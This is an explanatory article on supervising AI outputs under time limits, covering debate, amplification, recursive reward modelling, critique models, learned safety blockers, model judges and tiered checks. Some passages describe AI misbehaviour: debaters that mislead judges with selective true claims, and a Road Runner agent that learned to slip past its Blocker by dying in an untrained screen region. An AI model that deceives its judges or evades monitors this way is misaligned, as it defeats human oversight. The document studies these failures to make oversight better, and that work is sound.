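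Most of these experiments assigned each side an answer to defend. In practice, a model would usually defend the answer it believes or prefers. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by looking only at sessions in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, was assigned the answer the model would have given on its own. The judge tended to believe the consultant whether the answer was right or wrong. In debates, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often, but also rejected more right ones.

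Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose it gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and adding an opponent raises the judge's rejection rate by 40 percentage points for wrong answers and 10 points for right ones. The judge then catches four more errors but rejects nine more correct answers, so overall accuracy falls even though the false positive rate improves. On the article questions, judges were less accurate overall with debate than with a consultant who chose its own answer. A supervisor who wants to catch rare, serious errors might still prefer debate, but she would need time to deal with the extra rejections.

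### When the judge can check only a few facts

A judge who can't read everything may still have time to verify a few claims, but a successful check can mislead her if she takes it as a reason to trust the whole argument. Suppose an honest debater makes six true claims, a dishonest one makes five true claims and one false one, and the judge thinks she is equally likely to be facing either. If she checks one claim at random and finds it true, the chance that the debater is honest rises only from 50% to about 55%. If she checks five different claims and finds them all true, it rises to 86%. A dishonest debater can exploit a judge who stops after one successful check by surrounding the false claim with easily verified facts.

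Something similar happened in Khan and colleagues' consultancies, even though software checked every quotation. Consultants defending a wrong answer often quoted passages that seemed to support it and avoided those that disproved it. In 74% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from such a consultant.

This suggests that a person with time for only one or two checks should choose them carefully and treat a pass as weak evidence that the answer is correct. An opponent can help by naming the claim most likely to be false, as the debate proofs require. In the example, a judge who checks one claim at random has a one-in-six chance of finding the false one, whereas one check is enough if the opponent names it.

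A judge with very little time might read only the answer and the critic's first objection, then check the point in dispute. Khan and colleagues limited each argument in their debates to 150 words, and she could read an objection of that length in less than a minute. This approach depends on her being able to check the objection, because a dishonest critic can raise a false one against a correct answer, and she will have stopped reading before anyone replies.

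## Splitting the work into short pieces: amplification and recursive reward modelling

Debate saves a judge time by narrowing the disagreement to one point. Another approach divides the job into pieces, each short enough to finish within a time limit. Ought (2018) calls this *factored cognition*, in which each person or model does a small part of the thinking without knowing the larger problem. Amplification combines the pieces into an answer, while recursive reward modelling uses them to help a person evaluate an answer a model has produced.

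### One round of amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. A model could learn from how such systems turn out, but each new result would take ten years. It could also learn from people's opinions of the designs, but the design they prefer may be far from the best.

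With amplification, a person instead asks copies of the current model which design would be more useful, which would cost less, and what could go wrong with each. To combine their answers into a verdict, she has to decide how much usefulness is worth the extra cost. The model then learns to give that verdict directly. In the next round, copies of the improved model answer the subquestions, so she can take on a harder question.

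At the start of training, the model's answers are random, so the person works without its help and can answer only simple questions. The model learns to copy her answers. She can then rely on it for the simple parts of slightly harder questions, and it learns to copy her answers to those too. The process continues as long as the person and several copies of the model do better together than one copy does alone, even if they work very inefficiently.

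The method needs many examples of people splitting questions and combining answers, so each example has to be short. Developers can collect thousands of samples of ten minutes' work but not of ten years' work, so they hope to build the equivalent of the long samples from short ones. Christiano and colleagues reduce the human work further by training a second model to imitate how people split questions and combine answers. That model then produces the examples the main model learns from.

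They tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, the model received a fixed rearrangement of 64 items, like a particular shuffle of a pack of cards, and had to predict where an item would end up after up to 63 repeats. One can find where a card is after 40 shuffles by asking where it is after 20, then where a card starting from that position would be after 20 more. A simple program split the questions this way in place of a person.

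The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification used the splitting program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. If a person had done the splitting instead, at ten minutes each time, each task would still have taken 1,000 to 4,000 hours of work, and Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more examples.

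The experiment is evidence that the training loop can work when someone already knows exactly how to split the task. It had no human judges, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show whether people can split interesting real-world questions.

### The time and errors in a tree of questions

If people split a question into three, split each of those into three, and continue for four levels, the tree has 40 questions to split and 81 at the bottom that someone can answer directly. Each of the 40 takes two sittings, one to split the question and one to combine the answers, and each of the 81 takes one. At ten minutes each, the 161 sittings take about 27 hours of labour.

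With enough people working in parallel, the answer arrives after 90 minutes, because the longest path through the tree has four ten-minute sittings of splitting, one of answering and four of combining. Each sitting fits a ten-minute limit, but the whole task still takes 27 hours of reviewer time.

Amplification avoids running the whole tree. In each round, a person spends 20 minutes splitting one question and combining the answers, while copies of the model answer the subquestions. Once the model can answer the questions at the bottom of the tree, four more rounds of training could give it roughly the abilities of the full tree. A person's 20 minutes would then replace 27 hours of human work, provided the model had learned to imitate each level well.

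Errors are a serious problem in a tree this size. If every sitting has to be right and each is right 98% of the time, the final answer is right only about 4% of the time. To raise that to 90%, error-checking would have to catch about 97% of the mistakes, leaving roughly one in 1,500 sittings wrong.

If three people do every sitting and the majority answer counts, the final answer is right 83% of the time and the work takes 80 hours. With five people, it is right 99% of the time and the work takes 134 hours. But this holds only if people make mistakes independently and their answers are simple enough to vote on. If one sitting in a hundred would mislead everyone, the final answer can't be right more than 20% of the time, however many people vote.

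Errors in individual answers may matter less for real questions. Someone combining three cost estimates may notice that one of them is absurd, and a small error in an estimate may not change which transit design is better. In the theory of debate, arguments that tolerate such errors are called stable. As a simple safeguard, Christiano and colleagues' splitting program also returned a question mark when the answers to its subquestions were inconsistent or inconclusive.

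Even so, accuracy in the shuffling task fell somewhat at every level. The model was always less accurate than the combined system it was imitating. That system was slightly less accurate on each level's questions than the model was on the level below, because it needed several correct answers at once. In a variant described in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), a person also checks the model itself from time to time during training, with help from copies of the model.

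### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

In 2018 Ought tested whether people could solve problems by taking short turns. About 100 programmers signed up for a relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually need a computer program. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and notes to someone who had not seen the problem. The players took 281 turns on 40 problems, about 47 hours in total, and solved four of the problems.

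The organisers estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay spent an average of only 70 minutes on each problem, so many of the unsolved problems may not have received enough time to be solved by any method. The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone. They had not compared the two rigorously, and players might have improved with practice. Ought adds that some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, which makes it hard to attribute the failures to splitting the work.

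Still, the players' experience shows how a short limit can waste time. One player remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and occasionally needing the whole turn just to read. If each turn lasts *T* minutes and a player spends *r* of them catching up, a job that needs *W* minutes of useful work takes

*WT* / (*T* − *r*)

minutes of labour. With ten-minute turns, an hour's work takes 100 minutes if catching up takes four minutes, and 300 minutes if it takes eight. Doubling the turns to 20 minutes brings the second figure back down to 100. A manager who shortens the time limit to get through more work may therefore get through less.

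Making the pieces self-contained reduces *r*. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear task that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Ought also found it useful for players to write tests for each part of the program and to spend part of a turn simplifying the notes for the next person. In the longest relay, a mistake in one line of code was still there when the last of 41 players took over.

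Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions in which groups of seven to ten people split questions into a tree of smaller pieces. Most of the questions came from the reading section of the SAT, an American college entrance test, and in all but one session people generally had 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that would take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few.

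Ought concluded that the 90-second limit caused "frantic action" and may have made the problems harder than necessary. It became more optimistic about limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. This is a rare case of experimenters reconsidering a time limit because of its effect on participants, but the conclusion was an impression from exploratory sessions, and Ought did not measure how the two kinds of limit compared.

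### Splitting up the evaluation

In 2019 Ought switched from having people build answers in pieces to having them evaluate finished answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that people don't need to rebuild an answer that an expert or a model can already produce whole, as long as someone can tell whether it is good.

In these experiments, a judge chose between two answers to a question about a music review but could read only 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One defended an honest answer and the other tried to mislead the judge, though neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and another judge chose between their answers by the same method.

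Ought had not yet shown that this worked reliably. In one tree, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. To keep the trees manageable, Ought had the two experts agree to follow only one branch, which makes the method similar to debate.

A later experiment by Ought (2020) used smaller trees, based on film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert who had read a review wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false, and supported it with smaller claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges saw a single step without the others and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

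| What judges saw | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| The claim and quotations | 65% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| One step of a tree with smaller claims | 69% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Rejecting every claim would have scored about 51%. The figures in the table are also biased upward, because the researchers chose how to combine the judges' estimates, and how high a step had to score, after seeing the results. With two other choices, the larger trees were 59% and 55% accurate. Judges disagreed widely about individual steps, and the experiment could not establish whether the larger trees were better than the quotations alone.

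The false positive rate was low, but most true claims were rejected too. The larger trees averaged 4.2 steps, so if steps passed or failed independently, the 42% acceptance rate for true claims means that each step in the arguments for them passed about 81% of the time. At that rate, a correct argument with 20 steps would pass less than 2% of the time. Ought hopes that deeper trees will be more accurate because they can break difficult steps into simpler ones. Those simpler steps would have to be much easier to judge, since each added step is another chance to reject a sound argument.

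Each of the larger trees took about 32 judgements. One person could read a 5,000-character review (about 900 words) in four or five minutes, so splitting up the evaluation would save human time only for much longer texts or if models did most of the judging. Ought chose short texts because experts could easily establish the right answer. The experiment limited what the judges saw rather than how long they had, so it is evidence about missing context more than about deadlines.

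### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training a series of assistants to help the judge. The first learns a task that people can evaluate without help, and each assistant then helps people train the next on a harder task.

Leike and colleagues give the example of a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take a judge far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the assistants by judging their work. The researchers regard recursive reward modelling as a form of amplification in which the model learns from evaluations instead of imitating answers. A model trained this way could learn to write a better novel than the judge and her assistants could write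 together, as long as they could recognise that it was better.

The method depends on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues point to peer review, in which researchers assess papers that would have taken them much longer to write. They acknowledge that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions. If a model says that a contract contains no error, checking the answer takes as long as looking for errors oneself. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce. That works well when the model can point to an error in clause 14, but a convincing explanation that there are no errors may have to cover the entire contract.

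The time a judge saves also depends on how much she has to read before she can evaluate anything. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), people took about 2.5 minutes to read a short passage, 4 minutes to write a summary of it, and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Comparing was much faster than writing, but with reading included, the totals were 4 minutes and 6.5. The researchers made better use of the reading time by asking for about three comparisons per passage, which brought the average to 1.8 minutes per comparison.

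Splitting an evaluation also risks leaving something out. If the assistants check a novel's plot, grammar and style but nobody checks whether it is original, training may push the model towards copying existing books. Leike and colleagues suggest that one model could propose how to divide the evaluation while another looks for gaps. They leave open whether an assistant's small mistakes would grow as each model helps to train the next, or whether the process could correct them. The survey *AI Alignment* adds that people would need ways to detect deceptive behaviour in both the trained model and the reward model. At each higher level, the judge does a smaller share of the evaluation herself and has to trust her assistants more.

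### Summarising a novel from its parts

In an important early test of these ideas with people, Wu and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise books averaging more than 100,000 words. Software cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book. For training, people wrote summaries at various stages and chose the better summary from pairs written by the model.

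Reading a book took more than 12 hours on average, and writing a summary of it took at least another hour. Each piece of the divided task took 10 to 15 minutes, whether the person wrote one summary or made three comparisons. The text for each piece had to fit into the 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, that the model could process at once. The people training the model could therefore judge a summary of a large part of the book after reading less than 2% of its length.

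The time saving depended on checking only a sample of the pieces. If reading a piece and comparing summaries of it takes four minutes, checking all of the roughly 220 pieces of one book would take about 15 hours, longer than reading the book. Wu and colleagues instead spread their labellers' time across many books and trained a reward model on their judgements. In the time needed to collect 100,000 summaries and comparisons of pieces, people could have read and summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

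Two people read each of 40 new books in full and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than summaries written by people. Many read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir of his presidency never mentioned that he had been president.

Ratings of the whole-book summaries were also lower than ratings at any single level of the tree, because they reflected errors from all levels. The instructions made this problem worse by having labellers compare each summary only with the text immediately below it, which was usually a set of other summaries. If one of those confused two characters, a higher summary that repeated the confusion counted as accurate. Labellers also agreed with each other less when the summaries they were working from were less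 coherent.

The researchers got equally good results by training only on the first section of each book (10 to 13 passages and the summary that combined them). Further training on the whole tree made the largest model noticeably worse, though they couldn't rule out a programming error as the cause. So it is unclear how much people's judgments of the higher-level summaries contributed.

The study shows that splitting can make a very long task practical to supervise, but it doesn't show how good the supervision was. A poor summary could have resulted from misleading verdicts or from the limits of a 2021 model. People also worked without a time limit, so their timings don't show how accurate they would have been if hurried.

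### Judgements that need the whole text

The main objection to all these methods is that some judgements depend on many parts of a text at once. Wu and colleagues describe a model that saw only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the main character's hand, and summarised it as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he was asking her to dance. Similarly, a clue in a mystery novel may seem unimportant until the last chapter, and resentment between two characters may build up through details that are each too small to include in a chapter summary.

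Ought's judges had similar trouble. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but the evidence for that was scattered through the review, and no short quotation could correct the impression. The same can happen in technical work. If one function in a program returns a distance in metres and another expects feet, two people who each check only one of the functions may both find nothing wrong.

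Christiano and colleagues reply that people can often divide a question without seeing the whole text, and that the division need only help somewhat. They also point out that the trained model doesn't have to work through the tree, because it sees the original question and may learn to treat it as a whole. That could make the model faster, but it still learns to reproduce the tree's answers, including any systematic mistakes caused by splitting the text.

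Someone who reads a whole novel remembers much more of each page than a short summary can hold. This weakens another reply, that everyone reads a novel a page at a time. In Wu and colleagues' tree of summaries, a passage of about 450 words had to be cut to at most about 100 before anyone knew which details would matter later.

Judges could go back to the original text when a summary seems confusing or contradictory. Wu and colleagues considered allowing this but decided against it, partly because their models could process so little text at once. Many current language models can process a whole novel, so an assistant could now find the relevant passages for the judge. The judge would still have to notice that something was wrong, and would need extra time to read the passages. Ought similarly suggested letting the second expert explain what is missing from the evidence instead of only quoting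 the text, but had not tested this.

It may also help to say what information is needed before anyone summarises the text. In a small trial, Wu and colleagues added a question about the book to every step, so that the model looked for relevant details from the start. They could correctly answer 29 of 100 questions from the final output, compared with 10 from ordinary summaries. The model had to go through the whole book again for each question, which takes computing time but very little of the judge's time. However, the judge has to know what to ask, and a reader who doesn't suspect that two characters resent each other has no reason to ask about it.

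## Using models to save the judge's time

A model can save a judge time by helping her reach a verdict, for instance by finding relevant passages or pointing out possible errors, or by giving the verdict in her place. If it only helps, she still has to decide before her time runs out. A model that replaces her can judge thousands of outputs while she does something else, but she may never find out which ones it got wrong.

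### Questioning an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues gave their five-minute readers a chatbot that had the full text of the story and let them ask it anything. Another group, with no time limit, used the same chatbot on questions from MMLU, which is drawn mostly from practice tests for school, university and professional exams.

| Who answered | Reading, five minutes | Exam questions, no limit |
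|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Model alone | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| Person with model | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Four people with model, votes combined | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 93.5% | 90.0% |

On both tasks, people with the assistant did better than people alone or the model alone. In the reading task, the assistant closed about 63% of the accuracy gap between hurried and untimed readers, with people taking a third of the usual reading time or less. Combining four people's answers raised accuracy further, but four people using five minutes each spend 20 minutes in total, about as long as one person needs to read the story.

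The readers mostly used the assistant as a search tool. They asked for a quotation that supported its answer, or took an unusual word from its reply and searched the story for it. Both checks are much quicker than reading the story. The checks worked less well on questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, where the readers found that the assistant tended to invent things.

On the exam questions, participants also cross-examined the assistant by asking whether each option was true or false. They cleared the conversation in between so that one reply could not influence the next. They did this an average of twice per question, compared with 0.1 times in the reading task. Bowman and colleagues suggest that the time limit may explain why participants rarely cleared the conversation in the reading task. If so, the deadline kept them from using a good way to notice when the assistant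 contradicted itself.

The assistant also made people more confident, sometimes without good reason. The four participants' combined confidence reached the maximum of 99% on 84 of the exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. On the reading questions, it reached 99% for 89 answers, of which 88% were right. A supervisor who rechecked only the answers her team was unsure about would miss these errors.

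The experiment was also easier for participants than ordinary supervision would be. They saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. The assistant made mistakes, but its training hadn't rewarded it for misleading them. Excluding the participants who did best without the assistant, such as the likely speed-reader, also made it harder to see cases where the assistant didn't help.

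### Written critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write critiques, each pointing out a flaw in a summary. Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries of passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Some worked alone, and others saw eight machine-written critiques, starting with those the model scored as most helpful.

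To measure how many flaws people missed, the researchers had labellers write some summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether each critique was valid, and accepted 73% of those written without help and 71% of those written with it.

The share of invalid critiques hardly changed, but their number rose because people wrote more critiques. Valid critiques went from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones went from about 0.23 to 0.39. Someone acting on the critiques would have more valid ones but would also spend more time dismissing invalid ones.

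Labellers who were shown machine-written critiques found more flaws than those without help, but took slightly longer because they had more critiques to write. Finding more flaws in about the same time could also be useful under a deadline, but the experiment did not test that, since labellers had no time limit. They may have accepted some of the machine-written critiques too readily, as they edited only 15.3% of the ones they used.

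A judge also can't assume an answer is sound just because a model offers no critique of it. Saunders and colleagues used a model to pick the better of two summaries, either by having it score them directly or by having people judge how serious its critiques of them were. Direct scoring led to better choices, so the model could detect some flaws that its critiques didn't reveal. This gap didn't clearly narrow with larger models.

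In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied code rather than summaries. They paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, then trained a critic, CriticGPT, partly by rewarding it for finding those bugs. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience in the programming language and took about 50 minutes per example. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

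CriticGPT also raised more false alarms than people did. When reviewers edited its critiques, the results were more thorough than the critiques they wrote unaided. The edited critiques contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's originals but were no more thorough. The reviewers helped mainly by deleting false alarms, and they had plenty of time to do it.

A critic that raises more points is more likely to include the real bug, but gives the judge more to check. CriticGPT raised four points on average in its standard setting. If each takes two minutes to check and the judge has five minutes, she can finish only two. If one of the four is a real bug and they are listed in random order, she finds it half the time. Under a short limit, a critic that ranks its points well may be more useful than one that finds more bugs. McAleese and colleagues could make the list longer or shorter, but did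 not know which length would be best for people producing training data.

Critiques can also show a judge where to spend her time. The researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one person had already rated flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers again without a critique, they lowered the rating that much in only 6% of cases. The comparison exaggerates how much the critiques improved people's judgement, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had picked out. But that selection is useful, since a reviewer would find about four times as many bad answers per hour if each took equally long to check.

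In one of McAleese and colleagues' experiments, reviewers had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, and could not run the code. Critiques made no significant difference. The researchers think the critic was too weak for the task. They had sampled many solutions to find wrong ones that looked convincing, but gave reviewers only one sampled critique of each. They also used an early version of the critic. The result therefore doesn't show that 20 minutes was too short to benefit from a good critique.

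These figures come from models of 2022 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how many errors a current critic would find. A better critic would save the judge time searching for errors, but she would still need time to check whatever it reported.

### Copying a person's verdicts

A model can also learn to imitate a judge's verdicts and then take over from her. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Trial without Error* with AI agents learning to play three Atari games. They chose one outcome in each game to count as a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong.

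For about four hours, a person watched a slowed-down version of the game and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The researchers then trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, to predict which actions the person would have blocked. They set it to block anything even moderately suspicious, because a missed catastrophe mattered more than a false alarm. The Blocker then supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

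In Pong and Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the agent had to avoid losing a life on the first level, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000, which would still mean 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames.

Road Runner was harder partly because the agent gained from getting past the Blocker. If it died at the right moment, it could repeat part of the first level, where it scored more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent began moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker failed to prevent this, probably because its training data included few similar images.

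A copy can therefore do well on cases like those the person judged and badly on new ones. If it misses a share *a* of familiar dangerous actions and a share *b* of unfamiliar ones, and a share *u* of the dangerous actions are unfamiliar, its overall miss rate is

(1 − *u*)*a* + *ub*.

Suppose the copy misses 1% of familiar dangerous actions (*a*) and 50% of unfamiliar ones (*b*). If 2% of dangerous actions are unfamiliar, it misses about 2% overall. If the agent learns that unfamiliar actions get through and uses them in 40% of its dangerous attempts, the copy misses about 21%, even though the copy hasn't changed. Testing it on more of the person's original verdicts wouldn't reveal the problem, because few of those verdicts cover unfamiliar actions.

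The person's own mistakes matter too. The 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker were labelled while the game was running. After the failure in Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes reviewing those frames and correcting wrong labels. Retraining on the corrected labels made deaths 20 times rarer.

The human time needed to train a copy depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous. The researchers write it as

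*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*,

where *t* is the time a person takes per observation, *ρ* the number of observations for each dangerous one, and *N* the number of dangerous examples the copy needs. In Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds, *ρ* was 166 and *N* was 120, which gives a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, *ρ* rose to about 100,000. If the person had started with an agent that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching.

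Training a copy therefore takes more of a person's time when the agent is safer, because the person has to watch more harmless actions to see each dangerous one. Proving that the copy is reliable takes even longer. A copy that catches all 120 dangerous actions in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 2.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would require it to catch around 300 in a row. A person would need 11 hours to collect 300 dangerous actions at the rates in the Pong experiment, and about 280 days with the careful agent.

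Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, which lowers *ρ*, or calling the person back only when the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation. The second option would need a program that recognises every new kind of danger to decide when to call, which is close to the original problem.

Later work on robots has tried to let the copy keep learning. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a trained agent decides when to interrupt a robot, what the robot should do instead and when to hand back control. The agent learns alongside the robot, so its training can include situations the robot reaches only later. A person can still take over as a last resort.

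### How long a model judge should think

When a language model judges, its time limit is usually a limit on how many *tokens* (short pieces of text) it can write before its verdict. Researchers can vary this limit much more easily than a person's deadline.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small models that gave a verdict immediately with the same models reasoning first. The judges picked the better of two responses on RewardBench, a standard test for this kind of judging, where guessing would score 50%. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted in training.

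| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, at once | 64.0% | 44.5% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| 0.6B, after reasoning | 83.0% | 46.6% | 48.1% | 70.3% |
| 1.7B, at once | 86.5% | 46.6% | 71.6% | 65.8% |
| 1.7B, after reasoning | 93.0% | 60.1% | 71.7% | 86.9% |
| 4B, at once | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| 4B, after reasoning | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Reasoning raised the largest model's average accuracy by 10.5 percentage points and used 1.82 times as much computation. The delay probably grew by a larger factor, because a model can read many words of a question at once but has to write its reasoning one token at a time.

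Running the largest judge three times without reasoning and combining the verdicts took three times the computation and raised average accuracy by less than one point. The quick verdicts presumably shared most of their mistakes, as the verdicts of hurried people can. On safety questions, giving the judge a written list of criteria worked better than having it reason. With the list, it reached 95.3% accuracy and used about a quarter more computation than for a plain quick verdict. If the developers already know what the judge should look for, giving it those criteria can save time and reduce errors.

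*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on three tests of model judges, including RewardBench. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and programming, where the judge had to check intermediate steps. It helped little with knowledge or safety questions, and sometimes made verdicts worse because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

These studies compare reasoning with no reasoning, so they don't show how accuracy changes with the amount of reasoning allowed. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) varied the token limit for a 4B model choosing among candidate answers, cutting off its reasoning when it reached the limit. Limits of up to 256 tokens brought no significant gain, because the model spent them restating the task. Accuracy rose steadily beyond 512 tokens and reached 94.8% at 4,096, about the same as a much larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A very short reasoning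 allowance can therefore add time without improving accuracy.

More reasoning can also make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) studied models solving problems with token limits from 500 to 16,000. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, extra reasoning changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. This threshold was lower for easy problems. It may be different for judges, since checking an answer is a different task from finding one.

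The best model under a short limit may not be the best under a long one. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports that the ranking of models changes with the number of tokens they may use. A developer who needs verdicts within a second should therefore test candidate judges at that speed, even if a published ranking compares them under generous limits.

### Can more time make up for less ability?

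In Jayarao and colleagues' table, the 1.7B model with reasoning is nearly as accurate on average as the 4B model without it. The smaller model does much better on reasoning questions and much worse on safety. So extra time can sometimes make up for using a model less than half the size. But the 0.6B model stays below 50% on hard chat and safety questions whether it reasons or not.

Supervising a more capable system is harder than comparing two fixed responses, because the system may be arguing for a wrong answer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models of different ability supervised one another in four games, including debate. It used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point advantage means ten-to-one odds of winning. Each model had a rating for general ability, based on people's votes on its answers, and a separate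 rating for each role in each game.

The researchers fitted lines to these ratings and estimate that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the system being supervised is 400 points ahead in general ability, compared with 50% for a judge who tossed a coin. Encouragingly, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. Improving the judge therefore seems worthwhile, but the researchers did this by using more capable models, not by giving the same model more time.

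A rough calculation shows how much the extra time would have to achieve. In the Elo system, a success rate *p* corresponds to a rating advantage of

400 log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Going from 51.7% to 90% would require the judge's rating to rise by about 370 points, if a single debate decides the matter. On the same scale, letting the 4B judge in the RewardBench test reason first raised its rating by about 40 points on ordinary chat, 160 on hard chat and 345 on reasoning questions. Even the largest gain is below 370 points, and that judge faced no debater trying to persuade it. When Kenton and colleagues told the judges of their debates to reason step by step, accuracy did not improve.

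Extra time seems able to make up for part of a gap in ability when the judge could do the checking but hasn't had time. A judge that can't recognise the decisive step in an argument will probably still miss it after 4,096 tokens, or after an extra hour if the judge is a person.

### A quick check before a slow one

If most outputs are easy to judge, a quick check can clear them and send only the doubtful ones to a slower judge. With a quick check that takes *t*₁ seconds and a slow one that takes *t*₂, sending on a share *q* of the outputs gives an average time of

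*t*₁ + *qt*₂.

If a half-second check sends 2% of cases to a 60-second check, the average time per case is 1.7 seconds. Most cases finish in half a second, but those sent on take just over a minute. A system that has to respond within ten seconds would therefore miss its deadline in one case in 50, even though the average is well under the limit.

The slow judge also never sees the errors that the quick check misses. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and the quick check passes 20 outputs to the slow judge, including 7 of the faulty ones. If she recognises 90% of the faults she sees, the two checks together find about 6 of the 10. They take 28 minutes, compared with almost 17 hours for having the slow judge check all 1,000.

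In this example, making the slow judge perfect would raise the number of faults found to only 7. Sending her more cases would help more. If the quick check sent on 100 outputs, including 9 of the faulty ones, she would find about 8 even at 90% accuracy. The average time would rise to 6.5 seconds and the total to 108 minutes.

Zhang and colleagues use a related method to save computation. For each question and its two responses, a program called a router selects whether the judge answers at once or reasons first. The researchers train the router to maximize the number of correct verdicts while keeping average computation within a set limit. Because the questions may change after training, they designed one version for the worst mix of cases within a set distance of the training data. They report that when the questions did change, this version gave more accurate verdicts for the same amount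 of computation.

The router can still choose badly for a particular case, and a budget for average cost doesn't limit the time any one verdict takes. Its worst-case planning also covers only mixes of questions fairly close to those it has already received. A model trained to get past a quick check could produce something quite different, as the Road Runner agent did at the top of the screen.

To measure how many faults a quick check misses, a reviewer has to slowly check some of the outputs it cleared. In the example where the quick check sends on 20 of 1,000 outputs, 3 of the 980 it clears are faulty. If the same rate held over a much larger number of outputs, a reviewer would have to check about 980 randomly chosen cleared outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. At a minute each, that would take over 16 hours, almost as long as slowly checking all of the original 1,000.

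## When there are more outputs than reviewers can read

A reviewer with six hours a day for checking would need almost three days to find that one fault, and new outputs would keep arriving in the meantime. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for keeping up as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of outputs that need review in a period, *L* the reviewer time that one proper review takes, and *C* the reviewer time available. Six hours is 360 minutes, enough to give 72 outputs five minutes each. If 500 outputs arrive, reviewing them all properly would take 2,500 minutes. The reviewer can give each one 43 seconds, or read 72 properly and leave 428 unread.

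Suppose a share *p* of the outputs contain an error and reviewers detect a share *d* of those errors. The number of undetected errors is then

*Vp*(1 − *d*).

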